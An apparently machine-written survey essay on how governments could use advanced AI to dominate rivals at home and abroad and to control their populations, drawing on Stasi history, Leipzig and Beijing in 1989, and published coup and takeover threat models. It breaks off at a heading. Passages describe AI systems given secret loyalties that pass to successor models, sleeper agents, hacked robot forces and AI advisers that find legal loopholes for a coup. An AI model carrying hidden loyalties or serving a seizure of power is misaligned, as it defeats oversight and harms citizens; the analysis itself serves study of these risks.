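# How governments could use advanced AI to dominate at home, control their people and subdue rival states

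## Where the idea comes from and why rulers need people

A government could deliberately use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to dominate every other centre of power in the country, control its own population, and weaken or bring down other governments. "Advanced AI" here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at the tasks a state depends on, such as analysis, administration, hacking, planning and the use of force. Present systems do only some of this work, so much of the debate is about systems that nobody has built yet. The debate draws on AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause serious harm, and on a much older argument in political thought about what keeps rulers in power.

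In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, listed eleven kinds of people and groups that might want to build a harmful AI on purpose. The list includes militaries, criminals, doomsday cults and AI safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding. The second entry combines all three aims in one line, describing governments that use AI to "establish hegemony, control people, or take down other governments".

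They borrowed their argument from computer security, where researchers publish attacks as well as defences so that defenders know what they face. Hundreds of papers proposed ways to make AI safe, they wrote, but as far as they knew, none asked how someone would make it dangerous. The existing work dealt mostly with accidents, such as those caused by bugs, bad data or badly chosen goals. A system built to do harm might be a much worse problem, and they thought it deserved the same study. They left out anything that looked like instructions for building one and discussed two conditions that would help a malicious builder: closed software and hardware that outsiders cannot inspect, and the lack of any outside board to review dangerous research.

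Both conditions suit a government better than almost anyone else on the list, although Pistono and Yampolskiy do not say so. They imagine a conspirator who bribes a small country to stay out of a treaty against dangerous AI, but a large country could simply decline to sign. They also mention "national security" as one of the covers for a secret project, and governments are the ones who can invoke it.

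The 2016 paper doesn't explain how AI would establish hegemony, over whom, or against what resistance. It mentions governments as users of malevolent AI only in that one line and in passing in the conclusion, beside dictators and corporations. The part of the paper on government concerns a different danger, an AI that manipulates governments for its own ends. When Yampolskiy retold the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, he cut the list to nine and left the line on governments unchanged. The 2016 paper is therefore useful for naming the problem but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

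### What the words mean

Pistono and Yampolskiy never define hegemony. Here it means dominance by one government that no other institution at home, or no other state abroad, can effectively oppose. A government can have one kind of dominance without the other. A regime that has crushed its courts and parties may still be weak abroad, and voters may still be able to remove a government that bullies its neighbours. Population control means control of what people say, do and organise, not birth control.

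The 2016 paper applies the phrase "malevolent AI" even to systems that turn dangerous by mistake. A narrower meaning is more useful, limited to AI that its makers or operators deliberately build or direct to do harm. Robot soldiers and cyberweapons are dangerous by design, but an owner can also order a safe system to do something illegal or dangerous. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) had already separated these two cases by sorting dangerous systems according to when they became dangerous (before or after release) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through their surroundings or by changing themselves).

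For governments, an ordinary AI system given bad orders probably matters more. Software that summarises patient records for a hospital can also summarise intercepted letters for a secret police force, without anyone starting a weapons programme. Inspecting the software before release would do little to prevent this, because it has no defect at that stage.

Yampolskiy called deliberate malice the most dangerous case because a malicious designer can also include every other kind of fault. That is a reason to think malice could cause the widest range of harms, but not that it is the most likely cause of harm, and he did not estimate how likely it is.

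What counts as harm also depends on who is judging. Yampolskiy observed that an AI built by Islamic State to enforce its religious law would look malevolent in the West, and that an AI built by the West to enforce liberal democracy would look malevolent to Islamic State. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) partly avoids this problem by defining malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This definition applies to any form of government, so an elected government that uses AI to break a lawful opposition party meets it just as a military junta would.

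### Whom a ruler needs

Brundage and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, wrote that existing systems could already gather data on most citizens, but many authoritarian regimes found it too costly to use the data efficiently. Much of the cost is people's time, because without AI someone has to read the letters and listen to the tapes. AI lowers the cost because software can pick out the likely leaders of a dissident network, or find the few seconds of video that an officer ought to watch.

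East Germany gives an idea of how many people that takes. The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees by 1988, according to BStU, the agency that long kept its files. In addition it had about 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1989, or one for about every 90 citizens, by the count in the Bundesarchiv's *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS*. Together that comes to roughly one person in sixty. (The figure for collaborators may be too high, since it may count some people twice and include others who never reported anything.)

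These people also needed reasons to inform. The Bundesarchiv lists political conviction, a sense of duty, self-importance, fear of reprisals and hope of advancement. It adds that young informants often wanted recognition or security. A regime has to sustain these motives, because an informant who stops believing or stops being afraid can report less and less without openly refusing.

The secret police are only one of the groups a ruler depends on. Soldiers and ordinary police decide whether force is actually used. Officials collect the taxes and run the courts, and a decree has no effect if they ignore it. Taxpayers fund all of this, and workers produce what the state taxes and consumes, so they can hurt a government by staying at home. The political theorist Hannah Arendt noted in *Reflections on Violence* (1969) that Georges Sorel, a French theorist who thought of class struggle in military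 terms, ended up proposing nothing more violent than a general strike. She also recalled that, for Marx, a ruling class drew its real power from its place in production and used the state's violence as an instrument.

A ruler can stay in power without being popular, as long as enough of the right people cooperate. These people differ greatly in how much they can hurt him by refusing. A general who withholds his troops may bring down the regime, whereas one person's unpaid taxes are only a nuisance.

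In *On Violence*, the book that grew out of her 1969 essay, Arendt wrote, "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed." Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and its informers. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with this passage, which allows one exception. Arendt thought robot soldiers could remove the human factor and let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. Her essay had cited a forecast that such machines would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was wrong by decades at least. The argument that AI could end rulers' dependence on people starts from the exception she allowed.

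### Loyal or able

Rulers' dependence on people is made worse by the loyalty-competence trade-off, the problem that an autocrat's able subordinates are dangerous to him while the safe ones are often incapable. The observation is old, but the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin put it into mathematical form in what the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off in autocracies.

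Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, model a game between a dictator and his vizier, or chief minister, whom plotters may try to win over. A competent vizier is good at judging which plotters have a real chance of success. This skill protects the dictator while the vizier is loyal, but it also helps the vizier see when he would gain from treason. A less competent vizier can't tell which plots will succeed, so betrayal is riskier for him and he is safer to employ. A secure ruler can accept the risk of a competent vizier, but a weak ruler, who most needs good help, tends to choose someone loyal and mediocre.

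Rewards and threats do not solve this problem for a dictator. He can threaten to punish traitors, but he can carry out the threat only if he survives the treason, so a traitor who expects to succeed has little reason to fear it.

One of the model's two creators, writing in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), called it a "toy model", the kind that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. It leaves a lot out. Real rulers rely on family, faith and party, and they set rival commanders to watch each other. Gehlbach and two colleagues have been working on a newer version in which the right-hand man can try to replace the dictator through a palace or military coup. Still, the basic reasoning helps to explain why a regime with a huge staff can be badly informed and badly run, since the ruler accepts some incompetence in return for safety.

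### Leipzig and Beijing, 1989

Subordinates can matter without plotting. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched around the centre of Leipzig, in East Germany, where the law prohibited protest against the regime. DW's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* recalls that some feared a repeat of the killings in Beijing that June.

The authorities had prepared for bloodshed. In *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, Schneider (1990), who witnessed the day, counted three thousand police, twelve hundred of them from other districts. They had tear gas, dogs and pistols, and the drivers of the armoured trucks carried submachine guns and sixty rounds each. Hospitals set up emergency beds and had thousands of extra units of blood ready. A standing order from Erich Honecker, the head of the ruling party, required the forces to prevent "riots" from the start. When Schneider wrote,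 it was still unclear whether Honecker or anyone else had also issued a special order to shoot.

Part of the force did not turn up. The factory militias were mostly part-time volunteers whom the regime organised by workplace. Many had protested early in the year against training for street fighting, and in October many resigned or refused to serve because they would not act "against colleagues", according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records. On the 9th only one militia battalion appeared at full strength. Chronik der Mauer reports that five companies mustered between 40.2 and 58.3 percent of their men, and that half the fighters had stayed at home or changed sides.

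By the count in *9 October in Leipzig*, some eight thousand men assembled, and local officials made the decision for them. Leipzig's police chief suggested a retreat because of the size of the crowd. Nobody could reach Honecker by telephone, and the acting secretary of the local party then used his own authority to revoke the order to act. The forces withdrew at about half past six. This sequence comes from *October 9, 1989*, an account by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig. Schneider credits the crowd of 70,000 and plays down the role of local dignitaries who had appealed for calm.

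These explanations are broadly compatible, but none of them describes an officer who refused an order to fire. Leipzig is therefore weaker evidence of mutiny than short accounts suggest. It is good evidence that a plan to use force depends on many people. In this case, militiamen stayed at home, a police chief advised against the plan, and a local official called it off without instructions from Berlin.

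An open refusal in Beijing that May had failed. On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, was ordered to send 15,000 armed troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital to enforce martial law. According to the transcript of his court-martial, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he told the judge that the lines are clear in battle, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He told his superiors that they could appoint him and could also dismiss him. But he passed the order to the army's political commissar by secure telephone, adding that he would not command the troops himself.

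Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) notes that the transcript comes from a leaked video, which dates the trial to 17 March 1990. Xu disputed some of the words that witnesses attributed to him, but he and the prosecutor agreed that he had refused.

The army went in without Xu. Even a senior general can be replaced, and Xu had made it easier to bypass him by passing the order on. He also does not fit Egorov and Sonin's picture of the clever subordinate who betrays for gain, since he gained nothing and was arrested. The two cases suggest that refusal restrains a ruler when many people refuse at once, as the militiamen did, or when someone refuses at a point where no replacement can arrive in time.

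### What is in dispute

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI systems performed well on only a relatively small portion of the tasks humans can do. That description is now out of date. As of late 2026, general-purpose models write software, search it for security flaws, summarise documents in bulk and converse in many languages. Some work as AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using software or other tools, with little human direction. These abilities cover a fair amount of the desk work of an analyst or a censor. They do not establish that a government could run a ministry with such systems, let alone a police force or an army, and claims that it soon could are forecasts.

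Writers hold four competing views of the danger. Some think advanced AI could free rulers from needing people, which would remove the kind of check that worked in Leipzig. Others reply that rulers would still depend on people and that their own AI systems would mislead them. A third group accepts much of the danger and concludes that democracies should take the lead in AI, a position many others criticize. A fourth group thinks no government, democratic or otherwise, could control such AI.

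They part on five questions:

- Can AI replace officials, police and soldiers?
- Does AI surveillance prevent dissent?
- Does AI propaganda change what people believe?
- Could a lead in AI let one state subdue its rivals?
- Who could still refuse or restrain a government that had such systems?

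## How it differs from ordinary surveillance and propaganda

### Ordinary practice

Before AI, governments needed human labour at every stage of surveillance and propaganda. Some people collected information, others read it, and officials judged whether it mattered. Officers then carried out any resulting orders, such as arresting a speaker or closing a newspaper. Writers and editors produced the propaganda, which gave millions of people the same message regardless of their beliefs.

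In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective conducting surveillance reports where a person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one who is spying reports what the person said. Phones, bank cards and apps made surveillance cheap by recording movements and purchases automatically, but spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the conversations. Censors can use software to search for banned words, as China's do, but Schneier calls this coarse and easy to bypass.

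The Stasi ran into this limit with mail. According to *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025), it checked all mail coming from the West, but not all outgoing mail. Its informers covered even less of what people said. In *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, edited by Spiekermann (2014), the historian Gary Bruce describes Perleberg, a district of about 90,000 people with eighteen operational officers and about 600 informers. In a busy year the informers wrote a little over 5,000 reports, roughly one for every eighteen residents, so almost everything people in Perleberg said to each other must have gone unrecorded.

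Stasi officers also tailored propaganda to individuals. They spread distorted stories about a target that contained enough truth to be believable, which wrecked friendships and careers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) describes this as the Stasi's preferred method. But the work was slow, and Spiekermann cites an estimate that it directly affected only 1,000 to 10,000 people.

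### Four tests

AI could make surveillance and propaganda cheaper without changing what they are. The case for calling a system new is stronger if it interprets everything the state collects, acts on its findings as well as reporting them, replaces people who could have refused to take part, or has effects that are hard to reverse. Each of these can be a difference of degree or of kind, depending on how far it goes.

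Using software to interpret everyone's messages at first only extends ordinary surveillance. It becomes a different kind of surveillance when the state no longer needs a suspect before it starts. An agency with too few readers has to choose whose mail to open, and most people are safe because it has no reason to choose them. If software has already interpreted everyone's messages, an officer can start with a question, such as who plans to attend a protest, and get a list of names. Schneier adds that officers can also search old messages, so a person of no interest last year can still get into trouble for what they said then. He admits that the tools miss important things and get others wrong.

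Collecting everything is much less useful without the ability to analyse it. Over a decade ago, Edward Snowden revealed mass collection by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Ball (2026), who worked on that story as a journalist, writes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency collected more than it could analyse. The one success it could show Congress was catching a donation of $8,500 to a Somali terror group.

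Automated speed cameras already act on what they detect as well as reporting it. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) forecasts systems that notice someone littering or jaywalking, link the offence to the person's government record and impose a fine at once. Such systems would enforce many more rules and work much faster, but a machine that applies a fixed rule is still doing what a speed camera does. A system becomes different in kind when it also makes decisions that no rule settles and that officials have had to make until now, such as whom to question next or whether an excuse is believable.

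It can be hard to tell from outside whether software is only informing officials' decisions or in effect making them. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department had launched a programme called "Catch and Revoke". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025), the department meant to use AI to help review the social media of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials who study each case properly are still making the decisions, but if they approve a list without reading it, the software is in effect deciding for them.

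Replacing people with machines matters only if those people could have blocked something. A machine that did the job of the Leipzig militiamen who stayed at home would change far more than one that typed parking fines. East Germans could also refuse to become informers. Bruce writes that refusal had no bad consequences, although people did not know this at the time. A common way out was to tell a friend about the approach, because the Stasi then dropped the candidate. But when one informer, a teacher, asked to stop because of his Christian faith, his officer asked whether he liked his teaching job, and he went on informing.

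Each time a machine replaces a person, there is one fewer person who might refuse an order. This is a difference of degree, but it becomes a difference in kind when nobody is left whose refusal would stop the order. The number of people left is a poor measure of how close a government is to that point, because a dozen technicians who can switch the system off may have more power to stop an order than thousands of militiamen did.

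Surveillance also did lasting damage before AI. Lichter and colleagues compared East Germans who had lived on either side of the borders between Stasi districts. Each district office chose its own methods, so otherwise similar neighbours could live among very different numbers of informers. Where informers had been denser by one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties), people trusted strangers less after reunification, when the Stasi no longer existed. Their trust was lower by a tenth of a standard deviation, and their monthly income was lower by €84.

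Still, East Germans did get rid of the regime. AI would differ in kind from ordinary surveillance and propaganda if it led to lock-in, where a regime can no longer be removed or changed from inside or outside. No AI system has done this, so the claim is about the future. Lock-in also depends heavily on whether people who could refuse orders are still in place, because they are usually the ones who would have to undo the damage.

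### What it costs to read everything

The Stasi gives a rough baseline for estimating how far AI could loosen the limit on how much a state can read, although its numbers are disputed. Lichter and colleagues count around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers in the 1980s, or about one employee for every 200 people and one informer for every 120.

Other counts differ mostly in the number of informers. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk considers BStU's 189,000 far too high, and Spiekermann notes that an internal report for the Stasi's minister in 1988 listed 109,281. Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020) mentions accounts of 500,000 to two million informers. *The Stasi*, a history based on the ministry's archives, puts the share of adults who were officers or informers at about one in fifty.

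By Lichter and colleagues' count, a secret police as dense as the Stasi would need about 330,000 employees and 550,000 informers in a state with 50 million adults, nearly four times East Germany's 13 million.

Suppose instead that the state has AI read 10,000 tokens a day for each adult. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and companies charge by the token. In English, 10,000 tokens is roughly 7,500 words, enough for most people's messages, emails and posts and some transcribed phone calls. The total is 500 billion tokens a day.

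| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per adult per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $50,000 | about $18 million | about $0.37 |
| $2 | $1 million | $365 million | $7.30 |

Both prices are assumptions, so anyone reusing the calculation should substitute the current list price of a particular model. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact price. At $20 per million tokens, ten times the higher price, the bill would be $3.65 billion a year, which is a lot of money, but a state this size could afford it.

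No government could realistically afford to have people read every adult's daily text. At 250 words a minute, a person needs half an hour to read one adult's text for the day. Reading everyone's would take 25 million hours a day, or more than three million people working eight-hour shifts without a day off. That is one adult in sixteen, several times the share of East Germans who worked for the Stasi, including informers.

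If the annual reading bill were instead spent on salaries for 330,000 Stasi-style employees, each would earn about $56 a year at the lower price and about $1,100 at the higher price. The comparison is inexact because the Stasi's employees did much more than read. Kowalczuk estimates that only 40,000 to 50,000 of its 90,000 staff worked on surveillance at all.

The sum also leaves out other costs. The state must first get the text, which may mean tapping networks, forcing companies to hand over messages or breaking encryption. It must also store the text and transcribe speech. The model's answers and any second readings cost extra. Answering a new question about the past year would cost another $18 million at the lower price if the AI had to reread the full text. An agency would probably search saved summaries instead and miss whatever they had left out.

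Errors cost money too. If the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a country's 50 million adults each day, officers would have 50,000 false leads to check daily. Setting it to flag fewer people would miss more real opponents. Besides monitoring messages, the state must also pay for enforcement, such as arrests.

Foreign Affairs claims that nobody has to pay software to monitor people's messages. That is largely right, although the computing still costs money. Reading was the part of mass surveillance that no state could afford to do in full, and it may now be one of the cheaper parts. Most of the remaining cost is in collecting the messages and acting on them.

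### Four cases

The tests give quite different results for four systems that people often group together as AI surveillance.

| System | Interprets everything? | Acts as well as reports? | Replaces people who could refuse? | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras watched by officers | No | No | No | No |
| Automatic face matching | Only who was where | Not if officers decide | Very few | Partly |
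| AI agent that questions suspects online | Within the chats it joins | Yes | Some | Partly |
| Automated police force (does not exist) | Probably | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

A camera network watched by officers is ordinary surveillance, however many cameras it has. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* repeats a 2002 estimate, which it calls an extreme case, that cameras filmed the average Londoner 300 times a day. Ball explains that this changed so little because, although London has cameras everywhere, nobody watches most of what they record.

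Automatic face matching removes that bottleneck only for locating people. It can check every face against a list and show officers where a wanted person is, but not what the person is saying or planning. Officers still decide whether to make an arrest. The software mainly replaces the people who watched the screens, few of whom could ever have stopped an order. A later government could switch the matching off, though the record of who attended which meeting might survive. Overall, face matching differs from ordinary surveillance in degree, but the difference is large.

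An AI agent that questions suspects online goes further than one that only reports on them, because it would choose its own questions and follow up on the answers. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that post for months, earn people's trust and get into the private chat groups where protests are organised. Such an agent could also spread propaganda by arguing with the people it questions and trying to persuade each of them with a different message. The Stasi needed a person for each of these conversations, and some of those people refused.

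Ball calls his scene hypothetical but says that all the technology for it exists and is already in widespread use. That is a reasonable claim about the individual technologies, since present models can hold long conversations and summarise what they learn, but it does not show that hundreds of personas would stay undetected for months. An online agent can also observe less than a human informer, because it can't be with people at work or at home. Lichter and colleagues stress that the Stasi's informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

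An automated police force would decide whom to stop and then use force itself, with no officers who could refuse to turn up. Of the four systems, it is the only one that might lead to lock-in and the only one that doesn't exist in any form. Even if one were built, its effects would be hard to reverse only if nobody outside the ruler's control could disable it or cut off its power and spare parts.

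### Is any of this new?

Sceptics can reply that AI only extends old practice. States have always used whatever tools they had, and the Stasi relied increasingly on databases in the 1980s. Democracies also intruded on private communications. Spiekermann cites the historian Josef Foschepoth's finding that West German authorities seized over 109 million postal items between 1955 and 1972. After Snowden's revelations, Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, said that the surveillance powers they exposed would have been "a dream come true" for his service. He saw no structural difference between the Stasi and its Western counterparts, since in his view every intelligence service wants information on everyone.

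The sceptics are largely right about watched cameras and most face matching. Their objection is weaker against systems that interpret everyone's messages. An officer who could open only a few hundred letters a day had to leave most people alone, and that limit protected people whom no law protected. Without it, an agency's relationship with people who have done nothing to attract attention changes, even if its aims stay the same. The objection fails against a system that leaves nobody able to refuse an order, because every earlier police state depended on people who could refuse. But that system is still hypothetical, so this last point rests on a forecast.

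The tests also don't measure whether a government has the right to use a system, or what it wants to achieve. Roland Jahn, then head of the Stasi files agency, rejected Schmidt's comparison, saying that the Stasi existed to secure the power of one party, while Western services at least claim to protect citizens' freedom. Journalists pointed out that no court or parliament had supervised the Stasi. An elected government could run the same message-reading software as a dictatorship and get the same result on all four tests. The difference would be who could examine its use and stop it. Schneier thinks governments could ban mass spying but doubts that they will, because they have done so little to limit mass surveillance.

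## The view that AI could free rulers from needing people

Some researchers expect that governments will eventually be able to build automated police forces, armies and ministries. A ruler who had all three would depend on far fewer people, and perhaps on nobody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

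They assume future AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. The people they worry about include heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. An existing dictator could use many of the same methods to strengthen his hold on power.

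### The premises

Davidson and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. This is true today.
2. These people sometimes refuse orders that they think are wrong, which limits what a ruler can do. This is also true today, although Xu Qinxian's refusal in 1989 did not keep the army out of Beijing.
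3. AI will be able to do these people's work at least as well as they do. This needs AI and robots that do not exist yet.
4. Leaders will give AI these jobs, either to keep up with rivals or to get more obedient staff. This is a forecast about people's choices, and it depends on the AI existing.
5. Somebody can make the AI obey one person, openly or in secret. Researchers have built crude systems with hidden aims, but nothing that could reliably carry out a coup.
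6. A few people may control much stronger AI than anyone else has, so that others can neither match it nor check it properly. A lead that large would also need future AI.

If all this holds, one person could take and keep power without the support of many others. A ruler with a fully obedient robot army would hardly need better AI than everyone else, but better AI would offer other ways to gain power, such as hacking an army that obeys someone else.

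To show how large an AI workforce could be, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company's chips will perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Each would work around the clock, nearly five times as many hours a year as an American employee, so together they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion employees. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

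The low estimate of five million workers would equal a quarter of the world's research staff, while the high estimate of 50 billion would be several times the human population. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible. But the calculation only estimates how many copies a company could run. It assumes that the copies could do the work, matching people for each unit of computing.

People disagree widely about when, or whether, AI will surpass human experts. Many researchers and company leaders think it could plausibly happen within five or ten years. In a 2023 survey, the median forecast ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how this level of AI was defined.

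### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader rather than the law or the institution. When the leader's orders conflict with the law, the system follows the leader.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect this to happen by default, because many people would want AI in an army or ministry to follow the law. But even a leader with no plan to seize power has ordinary reasons to want obedient staff, and he has the authority to push for them. In one scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The manufacturers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. As a result, the robots would carry out some illegal orders without anyone having intended it.

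It would also be hard to write better instructions. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may each claim that the law is on their side. The instructions would have to make a robot obedient enough to be useful in a war, but not so obedient that it could take part in a coup. The robot may also have only its commander's reports to go on, whereas a soldier can ring his family to ask whether there is really a rebellion in the capital.

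An AI loyal only to its ruler would end the trade-off between loyalty and competence. It could be as able as Egorov and Sonin's clever vizier and have nothing to gain from betrayal, as long as its makers had actually made it loyal.

### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group against its apparent users. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy.

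The plot would begin in a company or state laboratory where AI systems already do most of the research. The laboratory's head tells them to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him, and few human employees are left who might notice. That model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Several generations later, an army buys a system descended from the first model. The army tests it and finds nothing wrong, because the system behaves normally until it gets the order.

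Researchers have built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their aims until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues say such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Giving a prominent system a secret loyalty would currently take so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. They distinguish secret loyalties from backdoors, which change a system's behaviour only on a few rare inputs. A coup would need a system that can pursue its hidden aim flexibly, in situations nobody planned for.

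Detection of hidden objectives might improve too. In one experiment, auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. So auditors have a fair chance if the developer shares its records, though a developer with something to hide would try to withhold them.

Replacing people with AI is a threat to a government as well as an opportunity. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to insert secret loyalties into AI systems. A president who replaced his generals with machines might therefore give control of the army to the company that built them.

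### Exclusive access

A small group could also gain power by keeping the strongest AI to itself, even if no army or ministry had automated anything. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer organisations to compete to build the most advanced AI as training costs rise, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Within each project, AI would take over the researchers' work, so fewer employees would need access to the best models. A head of state could still demand access, citing national security.

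The gap between rivals would be largest if AI sped up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, once AI has fully taken over AI research, software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. A rival four months behind would then be as far back as GPT-2 was from ChatGPT.

Some trends are making AI development less concentrated. A dataset of the most expensive models includes four groups from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability also falls to about a third each year, which helps latecomers. Davidson and colleagues know this but think the pressures towards concentration are stronger. Much of their case depends on AI speeding up its own development, and if it doesn't, rivals have a better chance of staying close.

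Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers more likely. A president could ask his private AI advisers how to get obedient systems into the army, and the head of a laboratory could use an openly obedient AI workforce to insert secret loyalties.

### A coup with automated forces

A coup can succeed with few soldiers if the rest of the army stays out of it. Davidson and colleagues mention the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A plotter would therefore need enough machines to take the key buildings and some way of stopping other forces from intervening, rather than a fully automated army.

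A head of state planning a coup might command military robots that give his orders too much weight, but he would still have to make sure that they would obey an order to seize power. Instead of sounding out human officers, any of whom might report him, he could have AI advisers search for arguments that the robots would accept. If the robots were trained to follow the letter of the law, a loophole that no human officer would take seriously might be enough. He could then send them to surround parliament and use hacked military channels to convince human commanders that the coup had already succeeded.

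If the robots did follow the law, he could try to hack them. Davidson and colleagues think this could work on many robots at once if the same AI had designed most of them, because they might share flaws. He could also build a private force in secret, in automated factories with no workers to report it. This last route would probably need the most advanced AI, because machines would have to design and manufacture the weapons as well as fight.

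After the coup, strikes would matter less because machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped him. An automated coup might leave nobody in the position of Leipzig's militiamen or its police chief.

### An elected leader who removes the checks

Military coups are rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues also worry about backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the limits on his power. They name Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as fairly mature democracies where this has happened without advanced AI.

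A leader could begin by using AI to exercise legal powers he already has. Governments often leave such powers partly unused because they lack staff. A tax office that can audit only a few businesses a year could, with AI, audit every business that gives money to the opposition. Each audit might be lawful, although choosing the targets by party would be unfair.

In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, the leader then replaces officials with AI that follows his instructions. This removes people who might refuse or delay his orders, or tell a journalist about them, and it matters most in bodies that exist to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. His private AI advisers look for legal loopholes and write messages that win his party large majorities. He finally stages a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign state and takes emergency powers. By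 the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can effectively oppose him.

A ruler might also care less about the public if most of the state's money came from taxing AI companies. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that get most of their money from oil or minerals become less accountable because they do not rely on their citizens' taxes.

Much of this route is office work, so it needs less new technology than a robot army does. It may also be harder to resist, since an official who would refuse to join a coup may see no reason to refuse another audit. But the scenario assumes that AI can win elections by a landslide and that only the leader has it. If his opponents had similar AI, they could answer his messages and challenge his legal arguments. Davidson and colleagues believe that safeguards could make AI-enabled coups very unlikely if work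 on them starts early.

### Amodei's four tools

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that appeared on 26 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He writes that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, that people are often unwilling to be as inhumane as a ruler might want, and that AI would remove that limit.

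Dario Amodei writes about what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can work on their own without stopping, and reports that he expects them within a year or two. He lists four tools that a government could use to seize or keep power.

| Tool | What future AI could do | How it would strengthen the other tools |
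|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Run swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that defeat any army or follow every citizen | Drones could act on what surveillance finds and deter people whom propaganda fails to persuade |
| Surveillance | Break into any computer, interpret all communications and list people who disagree with the government, even if they never said so | It would tell drones whom to follow and show which messages might persuade each person |
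| Propaganda | Give each person an AI agent that gets to know them over years and shapes their opinions | Fewer people would resist, and what they told their agents would feed surveillance |
| Strategic planning | Act as a "virtual Bismarck" that advises on diplomacy, war, research and the economy | It would decide how to use the other tools and might invent new ones |

Amodei explicitly links strategic planning to the other tools, and most of the other links follow from his descriptions. Together, the tools could stop a protest before it began. Surveillance would find the organisers, personal agents would talk their friends out of going, and drones would follow anyone who still went, while the planning system would learn from the result.

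None of the tools exists in this form. Amodei notes that most of the drones now used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. His evidence on propaganda is weaker. He points to "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs that current models can have a powerful psychological influence. These cases may show that some people are easy to influence, but they do not show that a government could choose what most of its citizens believe.

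Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people might control a drone army without needing anyone else to cooperate. He applies this to democracies as well, because laws that keep armies and spies from acting against their own citizens may fail when the tools need so few operators. Amodei has a commercial interest, since his company, Anthropic, supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies and he wants democracies to stay ahead. But he also lists AI companies, including by implication his own, among the possible threats.

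He doesn't think a balance of power between states would protect their citizens. Even if several governments had powerful AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no such AI.

### How dictatorships have ended

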